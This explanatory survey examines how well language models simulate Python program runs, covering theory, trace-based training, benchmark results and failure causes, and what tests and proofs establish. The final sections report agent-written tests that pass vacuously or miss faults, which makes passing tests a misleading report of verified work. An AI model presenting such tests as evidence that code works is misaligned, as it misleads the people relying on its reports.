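Computer scientists have since worked out how much written steps can add in principle. They compare a transformer to a circuit, a network of simple gates that pass on yes-or-no signals. An AND gate outputs yes if all its inputs are yes, and a majority gate outputs yes if more than half of them are. TC0 is the class of problems that these circuits can solve when the number of layers of gates between input and output stays constant. The circuits may get wider, within limits, as the input gets longer.

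A transformer that answers immediately can't solve anything outside TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the proof in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). It replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits. The number of layers is fixed, so the combined circuit has a fixed depth too. The proof assumes that the precision of the network's arithmetic grows only slowly with input length.

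Many step-by-step tasks probably lie outside TC0, such as tracking the order of five cups through any number of swaps. This is uncertain because nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in time that grows polynomially with the input, though most experts believe it is.

Writing out steps removes the limit. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer that writes about t steps can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. A Turing machine can compute anything an ordinary program can, but it may need many steps to do what a single line of Python does, such as sorting a list.

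In the proof, the machine's tape can be far too long to store inside the network, so the transformer writes one token for each step, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. To read the cell under the head, the network adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position. It then looks back to the last time the head was there and reads the symbol written at that step.

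The gain depends on how many steps the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal found that the steps add very little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can track the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

A transformer that writes t steps about an input of length n can solve only problems that a Turing machine could solve in roughly t² + n² steps. A long computation with no shortcut therefore needs a long text, however good the model is. For very long runs, the text must grow at least as fast as the square root of the running time, and the known method of imitating a Turing machine needs text proportional to the running time.

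These theorems are about what some network could do if its parameters had the right values. They don't show that training will find those values, or that any existing model has them. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also uses features that real models lack, such as attention that puts all its weight on the best-matching earlier tokens and none on the rest. (Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier parts of the text.)

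Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) came closer to real models in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* by using ordinary attention and coarse rounding. However, their network must get slightly deeper and wider as the maximum run length grows. They say that even these results don't guarantee that a model can learn the task. Transformers are hard to train on simple state-tracking tasks that they can represent in theory.

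Brösamle and Eckstein also studied saving space by having the model periodically write a summary and continue from that alone. For `f`, the summary would need only the values of `v0` and `v4` and the number of the next line. The amount of text the model has to keep in view then depends on how much memory the program uses, although the total text written still grows with the length of the run. They trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by trying out digits and backtracking. With summaries, the models reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size without summaries failed once their text passed a certain length.

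### Training on recorded traces

The main example of a model trained on traces is the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta's FAIR CodeGen team released with the report *CWM* (2025). The team wanted to teach the model what programs do, whereas ordinary training on code teaches a model what they look like. They ran a huge number of programs and used Python's built-in tracing function to save the local variables after every line.

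Most of the traces came from running over 120 million short functions on automatically generated inputs. The team added traces of about 33,000 solutions to contest problems, and of tests run in more than 21,000 prepared copies of real software projects. They also had another model rewrite 75 million of the function traces as explanations in ordinary language, and dropped any explanation that ended with the wrong output. The Code World Model first trained on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on 5 trillion more, 30% of which were traces, recordings of coding agents at work and similar material.

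In the trace format, each entry gives the variables first and then the line that is about to run. Two dots replace any value that hasn't changed. Leaving out the punctuation and the special markers between entries, the trace of `f(8)` would begin like this:

```
v0 = 8                def f(v0):
v0 = ..               v0 += 0
v0 = ..               v4 = 2
v0 = ..   v4 = 2      while v4 > 0:
v0 = ..   v4 = ..     v4 -= 1
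v0 = ..   v4 = 1      v0 *= 2
v0 = 16   v4 = ..     while v4 > 0:
```

The model learns to predict both columns, so it has to work out which line comes next as well as what that line does. The dots save tokens but make the model search for values. To write 16 in the last row, it has to find the 8 six rows further up, much as the transformer in the Turing machine proof looks back for the last symbol written in a cell. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) found that even with the dots, a long run can use up all the tokens a model is allowed before the trace is finished.

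To measure the effect of the traces, the team trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised the score for output prediction on CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions, from 44.6% to 73.9%. It didn't improve the score on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix reported faults in real software. The models scored 18.6% there without traces and 18.4% with them.

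Gaps in the trace data also limit what a model can learn. The Code World Model's traces leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to files. *CodeAlchemy* (2026), which describes another large tracing project, reports that about 75% of the files dropped out because their traces were empty or inconsistent. Models therefore learn mostly from programs that run easily on their own. A simulated run would be most useful for programs that are hard to run, and these are the ones most likely to be missing.

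### Traces or ordinary language?

A model could also simulate the run without a strict trace. It could cover all ten rows of the table in one sentence by writing that `v4` starts at 2, so the loop doubles 8 twice and the result is 32.

In *SemCoder*, Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on explanations of this kind, which they called monologues. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the monologues, and the researchers kept those whose predicted output matched a real run. On CRUXEval, the trained model predicted 63.5% of outputs correctly, compared with 50.6% for the same base model trained on traces in Nye and colleagues' format. Some of that lead may come from imitating GPT-4o-mini, since the traces came from a Python interpreter and contained no reasoning to imitate. The monologues were also less reliable than traces, because some reached the right output through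 wrong assumptions about the code, as Ding and colleagues found when they read through them.

The Code World Model can either write a full trace or reason in ordinary language, which allows a more direct comparison of the two methods. It predicted 87.7% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly with full traces, using 497 tokens on average, and 94.3% with ordinary language, using 1,164. Before the last stage of training, however, traces did better, with 87.3% against 83.3% for language. That stage was reinforcement learning on programming, mathematics and software tasks, in which the model practised reasoning in words. This practice probably explains the later lead of language better than any natural advantage over traces.

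More recent methods combine the two. In *StepCodeReasoner* (2026), a second model inserts print statements into a program, and a real run supplies the true value at each one. The model being trained alternates between reasoning and predicting the next printed value, so its mistakes show up in the middle of the run as well as at the end. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) starts from traces rewritten in ordinary language and adds reinforcement learning on output prediction. The aim is for models to check their own programs.

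In all of these methods the model produces the trace or explanation itself. Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024), in *NExT*, instead gave the model a trace from a real run and trained it to use the trace to repair faulty programs. They wrote the values into the program as numbered comments, so the doubling line in `f` would become:

```
v0 *= 2    # (3) v0=16; (5) v0=32;
```

This is much shorter than a row for every step. In this format, 95% of their repair problems fitted into 2,000 tokens, compared with 60% in Nye and colleagues' format. The researchers had Google's PaLM 2-L write explanations and repairs, then trained it on the ones that passed the tests. Its success rate rose from 23.2% to 49.3%. Much of the gain remained without real traces at test time, when the trained model repaired 40.8% of the programs, compared with 19.0% for the original model. A model trained without traces from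 the start did slightly better in this test, at 44.1%.

### Skipping through a run

Instead of looking at every line of a run, programmers usually use a debugger, which pauses a program at a chosen point and shows its variables. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate one. Given the program, its current variables and a command, the models predict the state in which a real debugger would stop next. "Step into" goes to the next line that runs, even if it is inside a called function. "Step over" treats a function call as a single step. "Step return" jumps to the end of the current function, and "breakpoint" jumps to a line that the user names. In `f(8)`, a breakpoint on line 7 would take the model straight from `v0 = 8` to `v0 = 32`.

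Beck and colleagues made their training data from the Code World Model's traces by choosing commands at random and cutting out the steps that each command would skip. They then fine-tuned the Code World Model on this data. The fine-tuned model predicted the next state exactly in over 90% of cases for each of the four commands. Most of its errors were in the values of variables, and it predicted which line the program would reach much more reliably.

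The table compares ways of predicting CRUXEval's outputs. Beck and colleagues always took the most probable token, while the Meta team sampled with some randomness, so small differences between the two models mean little.

| Model | How it reaches the output | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | One jump, in trace format | 58.1 |
| Code World Model | Direct answer, no reasoning | 66.6 |
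| Neural debugger | One jump to the function's return | 77.9 |
| Neural debugger | One jump to a named return line | 83.2 |
| Code World Model | Full trace | 87.7 |
| Code World Model | Reasoning in ordinary language | 94.3 |

Training on jumps raised the accuracy of a single jump by almost 20 points, so a model can learn to skip many of the written steps, at least for short functions. Part of the higher breakpoint score comes from the command itself, which identifies the line the function returns from.

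When Beck and colleagues made the model skip a larger share of a run, its predictions still became less accurate, and those of a smaller model with 1.8 billion parameters worsened faster. This fits the argument about fixed depth, since a longer skip means the network must do more of the computation without writing out intermediate steps.

A neural debugger can also work backwards from a result to an input that might have produced it, whereas an ordinary debugger can step backwards only through a run that has already happened. Many different inputs can often produce the same result. A sorted list, for example, could have started in any order. Beck and colleagues therefore accepted any input that actually made the function return the given output, and the larger model found one for 66.5% of the CRUXEval functions.

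## How accurate are simulated runs, and why do they fail?

On short functions, the best models now simulate runs almost without error. The usual measure is CRUXEval, which Alex Gu and colleagues released in 2024. Each of its 800 problems gives the model a Python function and a call to it, and the model has to complete a line such as `assert f(17) == ??` with the exact result. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr tested 14 models on CRUXEval in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, predicted 37.9% of the outputs correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both reached 99.2%.

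These functions are easier than most real code because they are synthetic and self-contained, and many only manipulate strings (pieces of text). A high score could also come partly from memorization, since the functions and their answers have been public since 2024. Spiess and colleagues therefore changed the inputs and the code to see whether accuracy would drop.

### Altered inputs and altered code

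Take this invented function:

```
def f(text, n):
    parts = text.split("-")
    return parts[n].upper()
```

The call `f("red-blue", 1)` splits the text at the hyphen into "red" and "blue", takes the item at position 1 and returns it in uppercase as "BLUE". A call with an altered input might be `f("red-blue-tan", 2)`, which returns "TAN". The function is the same, so a model that can follow it on the first input should be able to follow it on the second.

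Spiess and colleagues generated such inputs automatically and ran the functions to get the true results. For 684 functions, they had ten altered inputs that ran without an error. In separate tests, they kept the inputs and changed the code without changing what it does. In one version, they gave the variables common names from popular Python projects, so `parts` might become `request`. In another, they rewrote the code, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or adding lines that never run.

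| Correct predictions (%) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 99.1 | 96.8 | 99.1 |
| Altered inputs | 79.6 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| Functions with all ten altered inputs right | 56.1 | 82.8 | 97.2 |
| Renamed variables | 75.8 | 93.9 | 98.4 |
| Rewritten code | 76.4 | 87.9 | 95.8 |

The changes made little difference to Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points when the inputs changed and 23 when the code did, which put it well below GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model from the same company. The 11 open models in the study started with lower scores but lost only about one point on average when the inputs changed.

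The third row matters most to someone who wants to check a function on several inputs. If each of GPT-5.2's predictions had an independent 79.6% chance of being right, it would get all ten right for only about 10% of the functions (0.796¹⁰ ≈ 0.10). The actual figure was 56%, so the mistakes were concentrated in certain functions, and predictions for the others were more accurate than average. But ten simulated runs of one function are a weaker check than ten independent ones, because a model that misreads the function may misread it every time.

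### Programs that stop with an error

The call `f("red-blue", 2)` stops with the message `IndexError: list index out of range` because the list has only two items. Spiess and colleagues collected over 800 inputs that led to errors and counted how often each model named the exact error.

| Exact error predicted (%) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 14.8 | 72.0 | 48.6 |
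| Prompt that mentions errors | 80.6 | 88.5 | 98.2 |

The low scores in the first row are partly due to the prompt, which required the model to complete the assertion with a value and output nothing else, even though a program that crashes returns no value. For the second row, the researchers added an instruction to give the type and message of any error, along with an example. GPT-5.2 then did about as well as it had on altered inputs that ran normally, which suggests it could predict errors about as well as values once the prompt allowed for them.

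Three models given the same instructions scored very differently, and some errors were much harder to predict than others, so the prompt can't explain these differences. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 predicted 83% of errors caused by looking up a missing dictionary entry, but only 5% of type errors, such as adding a number to text. It also missed all 36 inputs that sent a program into an endless loop, while Gemini 3 Pro recognized 64% of them.

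Mentioning errors in the prompt can also make predictions less accurate. For the inputs that ran normally, the researchers gave the models a longer prompt that covered both errors and types. GPT-5.2's score fell from 81.4% to 76.0%, while the other two models' scores hardly changed. In about 4% of cases, GPT-5.2 predicted an error where it had previously given the right value. A real run reveals a crash without needing a prompt that mentions errors.

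### How much the models reasoned

Spiess and colleagues used each company's default API settings, which differ in how much the models reason. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists the model's default reasoning effort as "none". Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* says that models before GPT-5.1 default to medium effort, which would include GPT-5 Nano. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* says that Gemini 3 Pro reasons by default. The prompt also discouraged the models from writing out steps in their answers.

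GPT-5.2 therefore probably answered at once, while the other two models reasoned first. This is an inference, because the paper mentions only the default settings, but it would explain why GPT-5 Nano beat the larger GPT-5.2. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that OpenAI made GPT-5 Nano by compressing a larger model, which made it more robust. The difference in reasoning is the simpler explanation. Reasoning made a similar difference to the Code World Model, raising its CRUXEval score by almost 28 points.

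On programs that ran normally, GPT-5.2 scored 99.1% when it received the original function, input and prompt together, and 76–80% in every other condition. With the longer prompt, for example, it scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the altered ones. A lack of reasoning could explain the lower scores, but not the 99.1%.

OpenAI may have trained the model on text that included CRUXEval, so that it recalled the answers when the test appeared in its published form. But the longer prompt didn't change the functions or inputs, so it is odd that it removed the whole advantage. The 99.1% could also come from a run in which different settings let the model reason. Repeating the tests at fixed levels of reasoning would help decide between these explanations. Until someone does, the 20-point drop is weak evidence about what GPT-5.2 can do when it reasons.

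### Which lines run, and how to reach the others

Predicting the final value is only one way to test whether a model can follow a program. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) introduces DexBench, a benchmark built from 445 programs, each with two tasks. In the forward task, the model predicts exactly which lines run for a given input. In the backward task, it changes the input to make a part of the program run that didn't run before. For example, when the `odd_sum` function from the first section receives [8, 2], the line that adds to the total never runs, but changing the 8 to a 9 makes it run.

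The programs come from CRUXEval, HumanEval and PythonSaga, a collection with deeper nesting and more recursion (functions that call themselves). Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, had the highest scores for getting both tasks right:

| Claude Sonnet 4, one attempt (%) | CRUXEval | HumanEval | PythonSaga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which lines run | 91.9 | 83.0 | 59.6 |
| New input | 94.3 | 84.0 | 91.5 |
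| Both | 87.6 | 69.0 | 55.3 |

On the 47 PythonSaga programs, the model usually found an input that reached the required point in the code (the backward task), but it often made mistakes when listing the lines that would run (the forward task). The forward task is stricter because a single missing line counts as a failure, while many different inputs may solve the backward task.

A model's success at one task on a given program seems almost unrelated to its success at the other. This gives little support to Hasanov and colleagues' argument that the two tasks together test whether a model understands what causes a program to take one path or another. If the two results were independent, Claude Sonnet 4 would get both tasks right on 0.596 × 0.915 = 54.5% of the PythonSaga programs, and it got both right on 55.3%. The match is about as close on the other two collections, and for GPT-5 Mini and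 Grok 4. If a model understood some programs and not others, it would tend to get both tasks right or both wrong, and its combined score would be higher than the product of its two separate scores.

### When familiar symbols change their meaning

A model could predict outputs by following a language's rules or by relying on what similar code usually does. In ordinary Python, the two give the same answer most of the time. To tell them apart, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a small C-like language, puts its formal rules in the prompt, and swaps the meanings of common operators. Under the swapped rules, `+` subtracts, so `x = 7 + 2` sets `x` to 5.

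On short programs adapted from human-written code, Gemini 2.5 Pro still predicted 97–98% of the final states correctly, depending on the notation for the rules. GPT-5 mini fell from 99–100% to 79%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 93–95% to 3–21%.

In another version, the researchers replaced the operators with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, which the models had rarely seen. This reduced accuracy much less, and the Qwen model still scored 72–77%. The models could mostly apply new rules to new symbols, but many kept adding when they saw a plus sign. Programmers sometimes redefine operators for their own data types, so models could make this kind of mistake in ordinary work too.

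In the same study, the researchers also tested longer programs, with a median of 794 lines, which they produced with a fuzzer, a tool that generates programs at random. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the final state of 69% of these programs under the normal rules and 26–39% under the swapped rules. The number of steps can't fully explain the errors, because Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94% right on another group of programs that took almost as many steps to run (a median of 180, against 190). Those programs, which a model had translated from C++ contest solutions, had a median of only 106 lines, and their variables depended on one another in far simpler ways. Finding the right lines and values in long, tangled code seems to be a separate difficulty.

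The hardest task was to write out the full trace, with the rule and the variables' state at every step. The best score was 35%, on the same short programs whose final states Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always predicted correctly. Misnumbered rules explain part of the gap, since a single one makes the whole trace wrong. Even so, a correct final answer is poor evidence that the steps a model gives for it are correct.

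### Code from real projects

For *CodeSense*, Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected functions from 744 Python, C and Java projects and recorded what happened when the projects' tests ran. The 14 models they tested did badly even on short pieces of code. Given a single C statement and its input values, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini each predicted the result correctly less than 30% of the time. No model got above 50% on single Python statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only about 20% on blocks of three.

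These models are now old, and today's would surely do better. But the test was easier than real work in one respect, because Roy and colleagues kept only cases where the answer was a simple value, such as a number, a string or a list. Much real software passes around complicated objects that have no short written form.

One of the paper's own illustrations shows that people make mistakes of this kind as well. It contains a function in the style of C:

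```
void foo(int input){
  int n = input * 23;
  if (3465>=n>=2287){
    // dangerous code
  }
}
```

Roy and colleagues give 120 as an input that reaches the dangerous code. That makes `n` equal to 2,760, which lies between the two limits. But C evaluates the condition from left to right. It first evaluates `3465>=n`, which gives 1 for "true", and then checks whether 1 is at least 2,287. The first comparison can only give 0 or 1, so the check always fails and the code inside never runs. In Python, the same condition would work as intended. A person who simulates the C program by reading it can easily make this mistake, and one real run would expose it.

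None of these experiments includes a model newer than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 probably make fewer mistakes on all of these tests, but several causes of the mistakes lie in the task itself.

### How small errors multiply

A simulated run has to get many steps right in a row. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out what follows from this. Let p be the step accuracy, the chance that the model gets any single step right. Suppose that it is the same for every step, that the steps are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The chance of getting t steps right is then pᵗ. Setting this equal to a desired success rate s and solving for the number of steps gives

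H = ln s / ln p

where H is the longest run the model can simulate with success rate s. At even odds and a step accuracy of 99%, H = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 = −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. The second column below shows how quickly the length grows as step accuracy improves.

| Step accuracy | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at a 99% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
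| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Sinha and colleagues are optimistic because an improvement from 99% to 99.9%, which looks tiny on a test of single steps, makes the possible run ten times longer. The last column is more relevant for replacing a real run, because a substitute that is wrong half the time would not be acceptable. A model with 99.9% step accuracy can simulate only about ten steps before the risk of a mistake passes 1%.

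If the loop in the previous section's doubling program ran 1,000 times, its trace would have 3,004 rows. A model would need a step accuracy of about 99.977% to have an even chance of writing the whole trace correctly, and about 99.9997% to have a 99% chance. This program has a shortcut, because the answer is the starting number times 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but many long computations don't have one.

Measurements on real functions show the same general trend as the formula. Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions in each run, meaning each check of a loop or condition. Averaged over their 14 models, accuracy was 58.5% for runs with at most one decision and 33.7% for runs with more than 27. The decline wasn't steady, and it may partly reflect differences between the functions in each group. Gemini 3 Pro, however, did slightly better on runs with more decisions.

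The formula's assumptions also fail in ways that can help the model. It may go back and correct a mistake, or the program may overwrite a wrong value before using it. Some of the faulty traces in Nye and colleagues' experiments still ended in the right output. Other departures from the assumptions reduce accuracy.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy stays constant by giving models a task that required no planning. The prompt contained a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors after 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, that chance would not have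 fallen below 50% until turn 69.

The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones, so that they could choose what share was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, models with over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, and larger models were just as susceptible. Sinha and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

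Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models in their thinking mode were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct results instead of likely continuations. Another is that the model works out each turn separately. The researchers saw that its reasoning didn't refer back to its earlier answers.

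This is only partly reassuring for simulated runs. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. In a trace, one wrong value can make the final result wrong even if the model carries out every later step correctly. The model can't ignore its earlier rows either, since they hold the values of the program's variables.

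Reasoning also let the models do far more in a single turn. Without it, none of the models tested could reliably add up more than six numbers, and DeepSeek-V3 failed at four. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100. The longest sums that models got right at least 80% of the time were 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.99%.

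A program of 2,176 steps would probably be harder to simulate, because the value on one line often decides which line runs next. Numbers can be added in any order and in separate groups, so a mistake in finding one number doesn't affect how the model finds the next. Sinha and colleagues point out that their single-turn task could in theory be done in parallel.

### Losing the place in a program

Rahmani tested a task in which each step does depend on the last. The programs repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables, like the cup-tracking game in the previous section. With three variables, a typical line is `a, b, c = b, c, a`. The Code World Model had to write the traces of programs of up to 128 lines. Its accuracy collapsed on programs of more than 64 lines, and GPT-5's also declined with length.

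The Code World Model made most of its mistakes by writing down the wrong next line, such as `a, b, c = c, a, b` where the program had `a, b, c = b, a, c`. It then shuffled the values correctly according to the wrong line. When Rahmani inserted the true line at every step, so that the model only had to work out the values, it got 90% of the 128-line programs right, which corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.9%.

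Ordinary software can easily keep track of which line comes next in a program that runs straight from top to bottom. Once a program has conditions and loops, the next line depends on the current values, so the software has to execute the program to determine it reliably.

A model can also reach its token limit before it finishes the simulated run. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, this happened in only 0.8% of the CRUXEval cases and 4.1% of the HumanEval cases that Rahmani tested, but these are short functions with short inputs. At ten tokens per row, the 3,004 rows of the doubling program would take about 30,000 tokens.

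### Why strings cause so many mistakes

Most of the Code World Model's other failures involved strings. On CRUXEval, strings were 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. On HumanEval, they were 17% of the outputs and 44% of the wrong answers.

To separate the effect of data type from that of program structure, Rahmani had the model work through nested function calls such as `f(g(h(x)))`, with no loops or conditions. On data types other than strings, such as numbers, lists and dictionaries, the model got all 70 examples right at a depth of five calls. For strings, he chose 15 functions that it handled well individually, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. When these were nested, it got 75% of the examples right at a depth of two, 58% at three, 39% at four and 25% at five.

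The compounding formula predicts a much smaller decline. Five steps at 95.3% each should succeed 79% of the time (0.953⁵ ≈ 0.79). Something about combining the steps makes each one harder than it is alone.

Rahmani's explanation is tokenization, the way software cuts text into tokens before the model reads it. The pieces depend on the surrounding characters. On its own, the separator `-.` is a single token with the number 14863. In the string `a-.-.b`, the software cuts the characters differently:

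| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| `-.` | 14863 |
| `a-.-.b` | 64, 12, 12898, 13, 65 |

The separator occurs twice in the longer string, but its token isn't among that string's tokens. Python compares characters, so it splits the string into "a", an empty string and "b". The model receives only token numbers, so it must have learned which characters each one stands for, and it got this example wrong. In a chain of string functions, each call produces a new string, which the software may split into tokens differently. That could explain why accuracy falls faster than the formula predicts.

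The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Rahmani didn't run the direct test, which would be to train the same model on single characters and see whether the mistakes disappear. He rewrote some programs so that their traces showed more intermediate values, partly by handling strings one character at a time. Accuracy on CRUXEval rose from 85.0% to 90.4%, but on the nested string functions it rose by only 3 to 5 points. Handling every character separately also makes traces much longer.

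Some mistakes with strings come from getting a method's behavior wrong and have nothing to do with tokens. Hasanov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 confused two similar Python methods, `split()`, which by default cuts a string at spaces and line breaks, and `splitlines()`, which cuts it only at line breaks.

### Single lines that hide a lot of work

The compounding formula treats all steps alike, but some steps of a program take a model much more work than others. A processor multiplies 48,271 by 7,919 in one instruction. A model that writes out the working needs 20 products of single digits and roughly as many additions to reach 382,258,049. If it gets each of these 40 operations right 99.9% of the time, it gets the whole line right about 96% of the time. If a loop repeats such a line 50 times, the chance of a correct result falls to about 14%. Programs that encrypt data or generate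 random numbers do this sort of arithmetic constantly. In Roy and colleagues' tests, arithmetic was one of the two hardest kinds of statement.

The other source of errors was calls to library functions. A one-line call may run thousands of lines that aren't in the prompt, so the model has to rely on what it learned about the function in training. That often works for popular libraries, but it can't work for a company's private code or for a function whose behaviour changed after the model was trained. Putting the library's code into the prompt would supply the missing information, but it would also make the program to simulate much longer.

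Some calls return results that a model can't work out even from the full code, however well it reasons. The libraries in Roy and colleagues' tests included Python's `os` and `time`, whose functions can return the files in a folder or the current time. Those results depend on the machine and on when the program runs.

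## What do reasoning, tests and proofs each establish about a program?

A correct prediction of one run leaves open what the program does on every other input. Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the last position of x in a list, or −1 if x is absent. It begins with a plan:

1. Go through the list from left to right.
2. Whenever an item equals x, store its position in r, so that a later match replaces an earlier one.
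3. Return r, or −1 if there was no match.

Then it writes the code:

```
1  def last_position(numbers, x):
2      for i in range(len(numbers)):
3          if numbers[i] == x:
4              r = i
5      return r
```

The call `last_position([3, 5, 3], 3)` returns 2, as it should. But if x is not in the list, line 4 never runs and r never gets a value, so `last_position([1], 9)` stops with an `UnboundLocalError` at line 5. Adding `r = -1` before the loop fixes the function. The table lists what each kind of evidence covers, what it depends on, and whether it exposes this fault.

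| Evidence | Inputs | Property | Depends on | Exposes the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible plan | All | The algorithm is right | The reasoning, and code that follows it | No |
| Simulated run | One | The predicted result | Every step of the prediction | Only if x is absent and the model predicts the error |
| Compilation in Python | All | The text is grammatical | The compiler | No |
| Type check that tracks assignments | All | Types match, and variables have values before use | The checker and its rules | Yes |
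| Real run | One | What the program did | Python, the machine and its surroundings | Only if x is absent |
| Passed test suite | Those in the suite | Whatever the tests compare | The expected results, and all that a real run depends on | Only if x is absent in some test |
| Machine-checked proof | All that meet its assumptions | The stated property | The statement, the proof checker and the formal model of the program | Only if the property includes the absent case |

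### Plans, compilers and type checkers

A plan can cover every possible list, but the code may not follow it. *ReCode* (2025), which describes a way to train models with rewards for good reasoning, uses a review prompt that has separate questions about whether the reasoning is sound and whether the code implements it. For `last_position`, the reasoning is sound but the code doesn't implement it. Someone who reads only the plan will approve the function, because the plan handles the case that the code leaves out.

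Compilation also covers all inputs, but in Python it establishes very little. The compiler finds an assignment to r somewhere in the function and treats r as a local variable, without checking that the assignment always happens before line 5. Java's compiler does check this, and would reject the same function because one path reaches the return without giving r a value. Some type checkers for Python give a similar warning.

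Java's check can raise false alarms. If every caller made sure that x was in the list, the function would never fail, but the compiler would still reject it. A programmer could get the function to compile by writing `r = 0` before the loop, but it would then return 0 for the list [1] and the number 9. That wrong answer looks like a valid position, so it is harder to spot than a crash.

### One run at a time

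A real run on ([3, 5, 3], 3) establishes what the function does on that input, as long as Python and the machine work properly. Later runs will give the same result because the function uses only its arguments, and doesn't read anything else, such as the clock or a file.

A simulated run covers the same single input as a real run, but its prediction may be wrong. The risk is greatest where this function fails, since models often overlook errors unless the prompt mentions them. A model that has just read the plan could easily write that the loop finds no match and the function returns −1.

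But a model can also reason about many inputs at once. For example, the claim "if x is absent, line 4 never runs" is true of infinitely many lists, so no number of runs could establish it. Such reasoning is only useful if it is correct, and an ordinary chain of thought comes with no check on that.

### What a passed test suite leaves out

The input ([3, 5, 3], 3) is a good test in some respects, because it distinguishes a function that finds the last position from one that finds the first. It also runs all five lines and makes the condition on line 3 both true and false. A coverage tool records which parts of the existing code the tests have run, so it would report 100% here even if the function were missing a necessary line.

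Any test in which x is absent would expose the fault, and a random test probably would too. If a tool picks five list items and x at random from 0 to 99, x will be absent about 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). The programmer doesn't need to know the expected answer for each list, only a rule that every answer must satisfy: either the result is −1 and x isn't in the list, or the result is a position that holds x and no later position does. This method, called property-based testing, still tries only finitely many inputs, so a function could pass every test and fail on a list of 1,000 items.

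This problem appeared early in benchmarks, including MBPP, which had weak tests. In response, the EvalPlus project added tests to HumanEval and MBPP, creating HumanEval+ and MBPP+. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) lists both the original and extended versions as usual ways to evaluate generated code.

More tests don't help if they would pass whatever the code did. One way to check for this is to break the program on purpose and see whether any test fails. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, does this. In one task, it replaced the whole body of an e-mail-processing function with `return 0`. GPT-5.4's test still passed because it used only messages that had already been read, for which the correct function would also have returned 0 and changed nothing.

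A common check for a repair, that the test fails on the old code and passes on the new, isn't enough either. In an example from *SWE-Cycle* (2026), an agent's test imported a function that existed only after the repair, so on the old code it failed at the import, before testing anything. Tests can also be too strict. *SWE-sweep* (2026) gives examples that require the exact wording of an error message, so an equally good repair with different wording would fail.

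Tests leave out some requirements. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), four models produced 644 patches that passed the functional tests, but 221 of them (34%) broke separate constraints on how to make the change. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that, on 18 real tasks, agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that the projects couldn't use without changes, because of missing tests, formatting problems or poor quality.

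### When agents write their own tests

A model that omits the case where the item is absent when it writes `last_position` may well omit it again when it writes the tests. If so, passing the tests would show only that the code and the tests are based on the same mistake.

This may be why agents' own tests predict so little in *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software over several stages. About 74% of stages ended with the agent's own test passing. Of these, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 45.2% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test failing. Some of the hidden-test failures may have had little to do with the code's behavior. In 18% of them, the hidden tests didn't compile, often because the agent's code lacked a name the tests used or gave a function the wrong types.

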